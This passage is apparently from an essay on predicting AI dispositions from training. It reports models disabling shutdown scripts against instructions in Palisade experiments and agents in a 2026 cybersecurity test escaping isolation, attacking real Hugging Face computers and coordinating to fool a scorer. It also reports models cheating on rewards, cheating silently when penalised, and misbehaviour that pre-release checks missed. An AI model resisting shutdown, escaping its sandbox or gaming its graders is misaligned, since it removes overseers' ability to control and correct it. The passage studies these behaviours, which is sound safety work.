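In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research told models that a computer might shut down while the models worked through simple problems. Some models disabled the shutdown script, in up to 97% of runs in one version, despite instructions not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models might just have treated finishing the problems as more important. In their version of the experiment, the resistance disappeared when the instructions said clearly that allowing the shutdown came first.

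That is a good reply to the claim that the models valued their own survival. It is less reassuring about instrumental goals, because an agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its task is behaving as the theory predicts. It also doesn't cover every case. Palisade found that some models still resisted under fairly clear instructions, and that small changes in wording had large effects.

Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked real computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Breaking out was a means to a higher score, which can explain their behaviour without assuming that they wanted power. But their task was to attack computer systems,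 so they had more practice and more reason to do this than most agents would.

### Direction and distance

A model's disposition comes from its training, but the rewards used there probably don't fully determine it, so a forecaster who knew every reward could still fail to predict what the model would do. In the experiments at Anthropic, a sentence that permitted cheating changed what the model learned from the same rewards. Much of training also uses no rewards. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, is a particularly effective stage for changing how safely Gemini behaves.

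Incentives matter as well as a model's trained disposition. Nobody had to study the disposition of Google's model to predict that penalising talk of cheating would produce more silent cheating. A forecaster can use incentives to predict which way more training will push a model, but needs measurements of that model to judge how far training has pushed it.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* asks whether longer and more intensive training after the imitation stage will make systems less like the characters they learned to imitate. If it does, knowledge of human characters will become a worse guide to their behaviour, and the forecaster will have to rely more on what the later training rewarded.

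Measurements can also miss the behaviour that matters most. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that biased reasoning had become less common over successive models, probably because of changes to their training. But its pre-release checks had not revealed that such serious misbehaviour was possible. It has since added a test in which a model can solve a hacking challenge only by breaking the rules.
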